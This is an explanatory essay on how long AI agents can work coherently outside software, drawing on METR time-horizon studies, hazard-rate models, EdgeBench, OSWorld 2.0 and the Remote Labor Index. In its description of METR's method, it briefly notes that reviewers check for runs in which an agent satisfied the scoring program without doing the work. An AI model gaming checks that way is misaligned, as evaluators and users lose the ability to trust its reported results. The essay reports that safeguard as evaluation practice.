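# Whether AI agents can stay coherent for hours outside coding, and what that would do to the economy

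## What it means for an agent to stay coherent for hours

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking many actions, using tools and seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can search a folder of files, run a program, read the error message and try something else, for as long as the job takes. Programmers were the first to get much use out of agents, and by late 2026 the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies and researchers have also tried them on other long jobs, such as editing video, playing unfamiliar games and running shops, with results that vary sharply by task. That leaves open whether agents can keep up good work for hours outside programming and, separately, what would happen to the economy if they could.

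### One job, from brief to delivery

In a hypothetical but ordinary commission, a maker of folding bicycles gives an agent ninety minutes of raw footage, a music track, a logo and a one-page brief. The client wants a thirty-second advertisement in two versions, wide for television and tall for phones. The folding hinge must appear within the first five seconds. One rider never signed a release, so her face must not appear.

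On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives the model tools, returns their results, and determines what the model can still see at the next step. For this job, the harness might include a program that extracts still frames from the footage, another that transcribes speech, and an editor that cuts and joins clips on written commands. The agent could instead use ordinary editing software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which is known as computer use.

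The agent reads the brief, samples frames, writes a log of usable shots, picks a dozen, sets the cuts to the music and renders a draft. Frames from the draft show the hinge appearing at second seven. So the agent shortens the opening shot, which moves every later cut off the beat, and it then has to re-time those cuts.

The brief, the log, the frames and the output of each tool all take up room in the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. A long job overflows it. The harness then usually resorts to compaction, which replaces the older part of the run with a summary so that the work can continue. *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), an excerpt from a book on the AI industry, compares today's leading models to a consultant whom a client can hire only once. Each consultant can read up on what the earlier ones did, does a finite amount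 of work, and is then replaced by a new one. The summary corresponds to the notes each consultant leaves for the next.

Suppose compaction happens just after the agent finishes the wide version. The summary keeps the shot list, the timings and the need for a tall version for phones, but omits the note that one rider has not signed a release. Because a tall frame suits a close shot of one person, the agent builds the phone version around a very good close shot of that rider. The video is well framed, on the beat and exactly thirty seconds long, but the client cannot use it without her release.

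### Coherence, and what it is easily confused with

An agent stays coherent when it keeps to the goal, the facts and the plan, and maintains the quality of its work, over a long sequence of steps that depend on earlier ones. In the bicycle job, the agent did every step competently but did not stay coherent. The same agent might well have rejected the shot immediately if it had been shown the brief and that one frame together.

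Lost memory caused this failure, but coherence and memory differ. An agent could have the whole brief in its context window throughout and still take two hundred actions adjusting the colour of one shot, or declare the job done without looking at the tall version, while an agent with a small context window can stay coherent if it keeps a file of requirements and rereads it before each export.

An agent that is reliable on short tasks may still fail at long ones, because small error rates compound. An agent that gets 99 out of 100 isolated edits right may still ruin a job made of several hundred edits that each build on earlier ones. How fast errors compound depends a great deal on whether the agent notices and fixes them. Human editors make mistakes all day, but they still deliver because they rewatch the cut and fix what they got wrong.

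Evaluators therefore need to find out why a long run failed before they count it as a failure of coherence. If the agent used the forbidden shot because it could not tell two faces apart, the fault lies in perception, and a five-minute test would have exposed it just as well.

### Three meanings of "multi-hour"

People who call a task or an agent "multi-hour" may mean the human time that the agent replaces, the agent's own running time, or the number of dependent steps in the work. For the bicycle advertisement, these might be sixteen hours of a professional's time, three hours of running time (one of them spent waiting for renders) and four hundred steps. These figures are made up, but a gap like this between human time and running time is normal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page by a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that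 agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

The measures differ more for other jobs. Captioning two hundred unrelated clips might also take an editor sixteen hours, but no clip depends on any other. Two hundred copies of the agent could caption them in parallel in minutes, and a mistake in one would not affect the rest. METR does not count such work as long. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Exporting a feature film, by contrast, may keep an agent running overnight, but it takes a single command and requires almost no coherence.

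Headlines tend to mix different measures of how long an agent can work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls the AI company Anthropic saying in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building an entire workplace chat application. In December of that year, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as the highest score yet. The figures don't conflict, because Anthropic reported how long the model ran, while METR estimated how long a human would take to do tasks that the model had an even chance of completing.

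The number of dependent steps in a task comes closest to measuring coherence, but it is hard to count because one agent may do in a single command what another does in twenty. The usual substitute is the time a person would take to do the task. This is reasonable only when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another.

### Software as the yardstick

The best measurements come from programming. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time.

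To find it, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. METR then runs the agent six times on each task. A program scores the result, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for cases in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

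P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A small β gives a flat curve, and then the horizon shrinks drastically once the user asks for more than even odds. Opus 4.5 is an example: at 80% success, The Decoder reported, its horizon was 27 minutes.

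"Half the time" is an average across tasks on which an agent's success rate can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user who runs the agent again after a failure will often get a second failure, and may find it hard to know beforehand which kind of task they have.

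The time horizon has grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces it from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The best horizon was about an hour by March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February 2026. This growth exceeded informed expectations. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who joined METR's staff, wrote that her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, and that by March she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

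The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact hours. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR (2026) also disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer. These tasks raise the upper limit of what the test can measure, but timing a person over a week of work is still just as expensive.

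### Why code is a favourable case

Code is text, which language models handle best, so an agent can work on a program without seeing or hearing anything. It can also test its work in seconds. If the program crashes or fails a test written in advance, the agent can see the error before it builds the next fifty steps on it. And programmers have published an enormous amount of code, often with the history of how they fixed it.

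Quick automatic checks also help in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones, so every attempt needs a score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

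The bicycle advertisement has a little of each. A script can confirm that the film lasts thirty seconds, but not that the joke is funny, and the client may not know what she wants until she has seen a version she dislikes. Finished advertisements are plentiful online, but the rejected takes and abandoned timelines that would show how an editor made them mostly stay on the editor's computer.

METR's tasks are tidy even by the standards of software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own account of how they differ from real work: a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few involve a scarce resource or a penalty for mistakes. The graph still tracks something real, because its rise from about one hour to about twelve is too large to be an artefact of tidy tasks. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will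 replace knowledge workers. But with tasks this narrow, the results may not carry over from code to other work. The models did much worse when METR tried tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The task lengths agents can handle are also shorter when they do real work in software companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore around two to four hours, compared with about 12 hours on METR's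 tasks in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections based on METR's earlier chart are 33 to 41 times longer.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. An insider might finish the same task in a fraction of the time, so the same work can count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on a company's. In the critique, a gap remains even after adjusting for this difference by a factor of up to ten. METR's horizons are therefore best read as a measure of what agents can do on well-specified software work with an automatic check at the end. METR has found similar growth in other domains, from very different starting levels.

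### The claim in two halves

The claim under examination is that agents are unreliable over hours of work outside coding, and that if they became reliable, the economic effect would arrive as a jump. For example, an agent may cut a scene well and still fail to deliver an advertisement.

The prediction depends on how much human supervision an agent needs. If the agent goes wrong somewhere in a sixteen-hour job, and nobody knows where, a person has to brief it, check everything and repair the damage. This can take up most of the time the agent saves. An agent that is a little more dependable, enough for the client to accept its work after a quick look, removes nearly all of those hours at once. If many occupations consist of jobs of similar length, many could reach this point within a short period. The result would be a discontinuous effect, in which a small further gain in capability produces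 a large economic change. *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* similarly argues that the difference between automating 99.9% of a process and all of it can be vast, citing driverless cars and AI customer service, which still need some human intervention.

Either half could be true without the other. Agents might become dependable video editors while the economy changed slowly, because the bicycle maker would still need someone to negotiate with the riders, approve the film and buy the airtime. The argument for an economic jump could also be sound even if agents stayed below the threshold for years. A better score on a video-editing test is evidence only about whether agents can stay coherent. Whether the economy would jump depends on how firms divide up work, what they pay for supervision, and which tasks remain when the long ones become cheap.

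## How success falls as tasks get longer

The simplest account of why long jobs fail treats a job as a chain. Suppose that it has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that a single failure ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is then

P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes 90% of such jobs. An agent that gets each step right with probability p has even odds of finishing a job of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. The two agents would score less than a percentage point apart on a test of single steps, although the second can handle jobs ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length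 of job a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

The formula assumes that steps are equally hard, that failures are independent and that agents can't fix their mistakes, none of which is quite true of real agents.

### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced them with human time. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for every minute of work a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, given that it has not failed yet. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the result is the same curve,

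P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the human time for the task and T, the agent's half-life, is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work by simply carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday and Tuesday.

If T is 27 hours, about the longest horizon METR reported for public models on software in November 2026, the 80% horizon is 27 × log₂(1/0.8), or 8.7 hours. The 99% horizon is 27 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 23 minutes. Under this model, then, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a software task more than three working days long would be 99% reliable only on very short tasks.

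The constant-hazard model fits METR's data fairly well, but it overestimates agents' success on short tasks. It predicts an 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the later version of METR's original paper, found it four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was almost eleven times shorter. Actual success rates start to fall at shorter task lengths than the model predicts, then fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

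Ord changed his mind because of this. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls during the task when k is below 1. The reanalysis put most agents near 0.6 and people at 0.37. The choice of curve makes little difference in the middle and a great deal at the ends, as one can see by giving three curves the same 50% horizon of 27 hours:

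| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.86 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 36% |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% |

A β of 0.86 makes the 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which matches METR's finding. We can't tell from the data which row is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain. That is a problem because a lot of useful work needs about that level of reliability.

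The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even when no agent becomes safer as it works, so a falling hazard does not by itself show that an agent that survives the first hour has understood the job and will probably be fine. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with an agent half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. Average success is then 74% at 2 hours, 60% at 4, 48% at 8 and 40% at 16. With a constant hazard and the same 74% at 2 hours, success would be 54% at 4 hours, 29% at 8 and 9% at 16. The average falls more slowly because easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs, while the hazard within each task stays the same.

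In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, however precisely they are measured, and used repeated runs instead. If each task has its own constant hazard, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long, so the rate at which two runs both succeed should match the single-run success rate at double the length. If the hazard falls as the agent works, two runs mean getting through the riskier early part twice, so the two rates match at more than double the length, and if the hazard rises, they match at less than double.

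Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models show a rise on the full set of tasks, but none does on the tasks for which METR had timed people. A rise could also mean only that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. So there is currently no good evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and a little evidence that they become more likely to.

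### Catching mistakes

Agents can often go back and fix their mistakes, a possibility the chain formula excludes. Let c be the share of mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before they do damage. The effective error rate per step is then (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred and fails to repair one in ten of those mistakes, so it performs as if p were 0.999. Its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%, even though it is no better at any single step.

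In the arithmetic, halving an agent's error rate doubles the length of job it can handle, and so does halving the share of errors it fails to correct. In practice, there are reasons to think recovery matters more than accuracy. To become more accurate, an agent has to get better at each of the many things it does, whereas one good check at the end of a stage can catch errors from fifty different steps, whatever caused them. Greater accuracy also can't prevent outside problems, such as a page failing to load or a client changing her mind. And if one error makes the next more likely, fixing it early helps prevent later ones.

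An agent also cannot recover from every mistake, because it cannot unsend an email or notice that it has broken a requirement it no longer has. In the bicycle advertisement, the agent could have rewatched the phone version repeatedly without finding anything wrong, because the summary had dropped the note about the rider.

Some evidence suggests that better recovery from mistakes drove much of the early progress. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, released a year later. In 12 of its runs, the older model failed by repeating an action that did not work, compared with only 2 for o1. Giving up too early became the most common fault, rising from 8 cases to 16. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the change in the kind of failure is large.

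People's success rates still seem to fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer. Ord noticed that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but the testers were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed subtasks, but warned that a mixture of stronger and weaker testers would also flatten the curve, as a mixture of tasks does.

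### Longer without being harder

An eight-hour task usually takes more steps and more thought than an eight-minute one. Sinha and colleagues wanted to change only the number of steps, so they gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the words and kept the dictionary in view, so the model needed no plan or outside knowledge.

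All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, answering without writing out any reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by the fifteenth turn. The models were getting worse as they went, because a constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the rate on the first turn.

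Accuracy might have fallen because the history had become too long for the model to use well, or because the model's earlier mistakes led it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier answers in the history. When all of them were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. A language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

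The two problems, long histories and a model's own past errors, have different remedies. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a long correct history, but their own errors still made them less accurate. Reasoning removed that effect. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering did equally well at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the old answers also helped, but telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

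Reasoning also greatly extended how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, none of the large models could reliably add more than six numbers. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since today's leading agents all reason, the failure that Sinha and colleagues found is probably not what stops them now. The test is also very different from real work, because every word leads to one right number and the agent never has to choose between actions. A good score is therefore necessary for coherence over a long job but far from sufficient.

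Models have also become much better at finding things in long contexts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test in which the model has to retrieve one of eight similar passages from a very long conversation. At lengths of roughly half a million to a million tokens (word fragments), Astra scored 96.3%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. OpenAI also changed how its coding tool, Codex, handles a full context window. Instead of repeatedly compacting its context, Astra can keep notes and search the earlier windows, so it can recover a requirement that its notes left out, which was the failure in the bicycle example. This helps only if the agent searches, and the retrieval test doesn't measure whether it will, because the test tells the model what to look for.

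### Twelve hours with a judge

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research arm, Seed, tests agents in runs of at least twelve hours. Its 134 tasks took experts an average of 57 hours each. Each of five models attempted every task three times. An agent could test its work locally as often as it liked, and could also submit it to a separate judge that scored it on hidden criteria and returned feedback.

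Scores rose quickly and then slowly. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, and gained only 0.4 points in the final two hours. The same S-shaped curve, plotted against the logarithm of time, fitted each of the six families of task. But the curve records the best score so far, so it would not fall if an agent ruined a good draft in hour nine. The results show that agents keep finding improvements for many hours, but not whether their final work is their best.

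Code was the strongest family for every model:

| Family | Tasks | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 36 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 30.0 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 37.0 |
| Games | 8 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 16.9 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 21.5 |

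Task families have different scoring rules, so a 47 in one is not necessarily worse than a 67 in another. Much of the scientific and optimisation work consists of writing programs. The families furthest from coding are games and knowledge work, which covers deliverables from finance, education, healthcare and law that would take a professional about three days. Model scores are unusually close on knowledge work, where ten points separate the best from the worst, compared with 24 in software and 41 in mathematics. Opus 4.8 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by much more on proofs than on knowledge work.

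The most useful experiment for the theory compared one continuous run with several fresh starts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked for twelve hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best one counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The restarts should have scored higher if an agent's own history mostly hurt its performance, as it did for the models in the adding test. A larger context window also helped. With a million tokens, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher than with 200,000 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although it could keep files in both cases.

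Feedback probably accounts for much of this. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructed the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least a tenth of a point. The agent could tell which submissions helped because a judge scored them. A client who had commissioned an advertisement would not mark 224 drafts. *EdgeBench* therefore shows that an agent can stay productive for twelve hours outside coding when it gets reliable feedback, which many jobs don't provide.

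### Horizons outside software

*EdgeBench* leaves out tasks that depend mainly on operating a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, was the first systematic comparison to include them. METR took nine existing tests, estimated how long people would need for the tasks and fitted the same kind of curve as before. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics contests and science questions. For computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a couple of minutes.

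Growth rates were much more alike. Horizons in the software and reasoning group were doubling every two to six months, and computer use was improving about as fast, though it was roughly two years behind. Driving improved more slowly, with the distance Tesla's system could cover between failures doubling in about 20 months. METR warned that its estimates were noisy, particularly for computer use, where it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The short horizon for computer use may not have reflected poor coherence, since the makers of the main test had traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks.

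In some domains task length hardly mattered, so a time horizon means very little there. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR's sensible explanation is that a question about an hour-long film takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short clip, so errors have no more chances to compound. Likewise, the price of a freelance programming job did little to predict whether a model could do it.

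### Where computer use stands

METR's main source for computer use was *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop. People could do about 72% of them, and the best model when OSWorld launched could do 12%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2%. The tasks are small and typically take people about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives as examples adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet to another format.

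XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guide, finding the amounts among messy receipts, matching them against email and bank records, and recovering an employee number from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence conflicts, so the agent has to ask the user before submitting. A script checks the final state against about 27 checkpoints per task.

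In June 2026 the best agent, Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and passed 54.8% of the checkpoints by weight. Success fell as tasks got longer, roughly as the theory suggests. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The longest group contains few tasks, so the zero is less certain than the overall decline.

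The agents could mostly click and type well enough. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes their failures to losing track of stated constraints, missing messages that arrived partway through the task, guessing instead of asking, and not checking the result. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of what any agent did. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that notices nothing wrong has nothing to repair. But combined with the unchecked results, it suggests that c, the share of mistakes caught, was low.

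Newer models do considerably better. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes of running time per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores on the subset of tasks that need no internet connection, so they do not mean that Astra finishes 72.6% of the jobs. According to a summary of Anthropic's results by Vellum, an AI software company, Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% but completed only 41.7% of tasks in full. The completion rate matters more to a client who wants an expense claim filed. Anthropic used altered task files, so its results cannot be compared directly with Astra's or with the June figures.

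If an agent fully completes about two in five tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, and the curve has its usual slope, a rough guess for its 50% horizon is around an hour. The figure was about two minutes in early 2025, so it has grown thirtyfold in perhaps a year and a half. That is in line with the fast growth METR expected, but the horizon for computer use is still about 25 times shorter than the one for software.

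### Missing nines or missing context

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. On the compounding account, agents fail at long jobs because they have too few nines, and each extra nine lets them do jobs ten times as long. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the main obstacles had instead become lack of context and the breadth of the task. He said agents could handle intellectually difficult problems if someone defined the problem closely and gave them the relevant material, but struggled when the work was spread over many places or when they had to find out what it involved.

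The two diagnoses predict different patterns of failure. An agent that isn't reliable enough fails more or less at random, so it may well succeed on a second attempt, while one that lacks a necessary fact will still lack it. METR's repeated runs look more like the second case. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 show a similar pattern. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in ten million. It completed one in five, so it must have been very good at some tasks and poor at others.

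A comparison by Kwa and colleagues also supports Douglas's view. They gave agents real issues from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, and worse than one would predict from the maintainers'. They performed like capable newcomers, whose main disadvantage is not knowing the project.

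Douglas's account does not rule out compounding, however. The models in the adding test had all the context they needed and still failed within fifteen turns, until reasoning fixed the problem. Breadth and length are also hard to separate, since a job spread over six applications gives an agent more facts to track and more chances to lose one. An error on a long run can also become a missing piece of context, as when compaction drops a requirement that the agent needs later.

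For current agents outside coding, missing context seems to be the larger part of the problem. The weakest results in *OSWORLD 2.0* came on tasks where the agent had to infer something unstated, keep track of many items, or reconcile conflicting records. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so allowing more steps did little to help. If missing context is the larger part of the problem, improving accuracy per step will help less than the chain formula predicts, and agents will gain more from access to a firm's records, memory that lasts through a long run, and asking when they don't know something.

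## Video editing and other paid projects judged against professional work

In the office tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents often failed because they missed a fact or never asked for it. Freelance projects are simpler in that respect because the client usually describes the whole job in a brief and supplies the files. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index*, a test made from such projects, for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best figure was 41.3%.

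### How the index works

Most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) are jobs that freelancers had done for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 for each old work sample, collected 550 projects and kept 240, which cover 23 fields, including video and animation, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and the longest took 450. The median price was $200, and the whole set was worth $143,991.

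An agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Reviewers had checked that these contained everything necessary, and in 2025 agents were instructed not to ask questions. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's. They decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority verdict determines whether a project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

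Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Graders now judge the work as a whole, and they forgive a flaw if the professional's version has a similar one. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes on average. The researchers rechecked all the work that graders had passed, and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects.

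Those checks date from when most of the agents' work was obviously bad, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. A grader with twenty minutes will easily reject an eight-second film that should last eight minutes, but may miss a wrong dimension in a convincing floor plan. Recent scores could therefore be a little too high.

RLI is also not a random sample of remote work. It excludes jobs that require teamwork or conversation with the client, and jobs whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the test easier. But Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of the projects, and that makes the test harder.

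### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The July 2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from a leaderboard reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date of results | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
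| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. It corresponds to 35 passes, which would be 14.6% of the full set if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that those 22 were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so Fable 5 was unlikely to fail them all. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes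 out of 240, so it apparently passed about three of them.

The Center for AI Safety says the top score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. This pace can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Progress between those endpoints was uneven. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and the next version more than doubled that. All-or-nothing acceptance makes large jumps likely, because a model that gets somewhat better at everything can turn many near misses into passes at once. A score near zero can hide progress for the same reason. In 2025, when every agent scored below 3%, graders who compared pairs of agents' work already tended to prefer the newer models' work.

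In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) takes the 41.3% score as a sign of fast and serious change, but notes that it comes from a restricted set of projects and leaves out the institutional and social side of employment. It should therefore not be read as a share of jobs. It also doesn't show how well agents do in any one field, such as video.

### A sixty-second advertisement

One RLI project is an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a firm called Skyline Tree Services. The client wanted flat, two-dimensional animation that explained trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health, and made viewers trust the firm. The client also asked for bold lettering, natural colours, icons, a little character movement and smooth transitions. The only input file was a recording of the voiceover.

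To turn a voice recording into an animated film, an agent has to transcribe the recording, note when each sentence starts, plan a scene for each sentence, draw all the scenes in one style, animate them to fit the voice and render the film. The recording makes it easier to stay coherent because it fixes the script, the order and the timing. An agent that loses its place can go back to the transcript.

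Graders rejected the version that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made in 2025. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published frames from the introduction, consultation and safety section of new versions by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The newer models' animation was smoother and matched the voiceover better, but even Fable 5's film was not good enough to pass as finished work. The Center commented on visual quality and timing and mentioned no missing scenes or forgotten instructions, so the agents seem to have got through the whole script but fallen short on workmanship.

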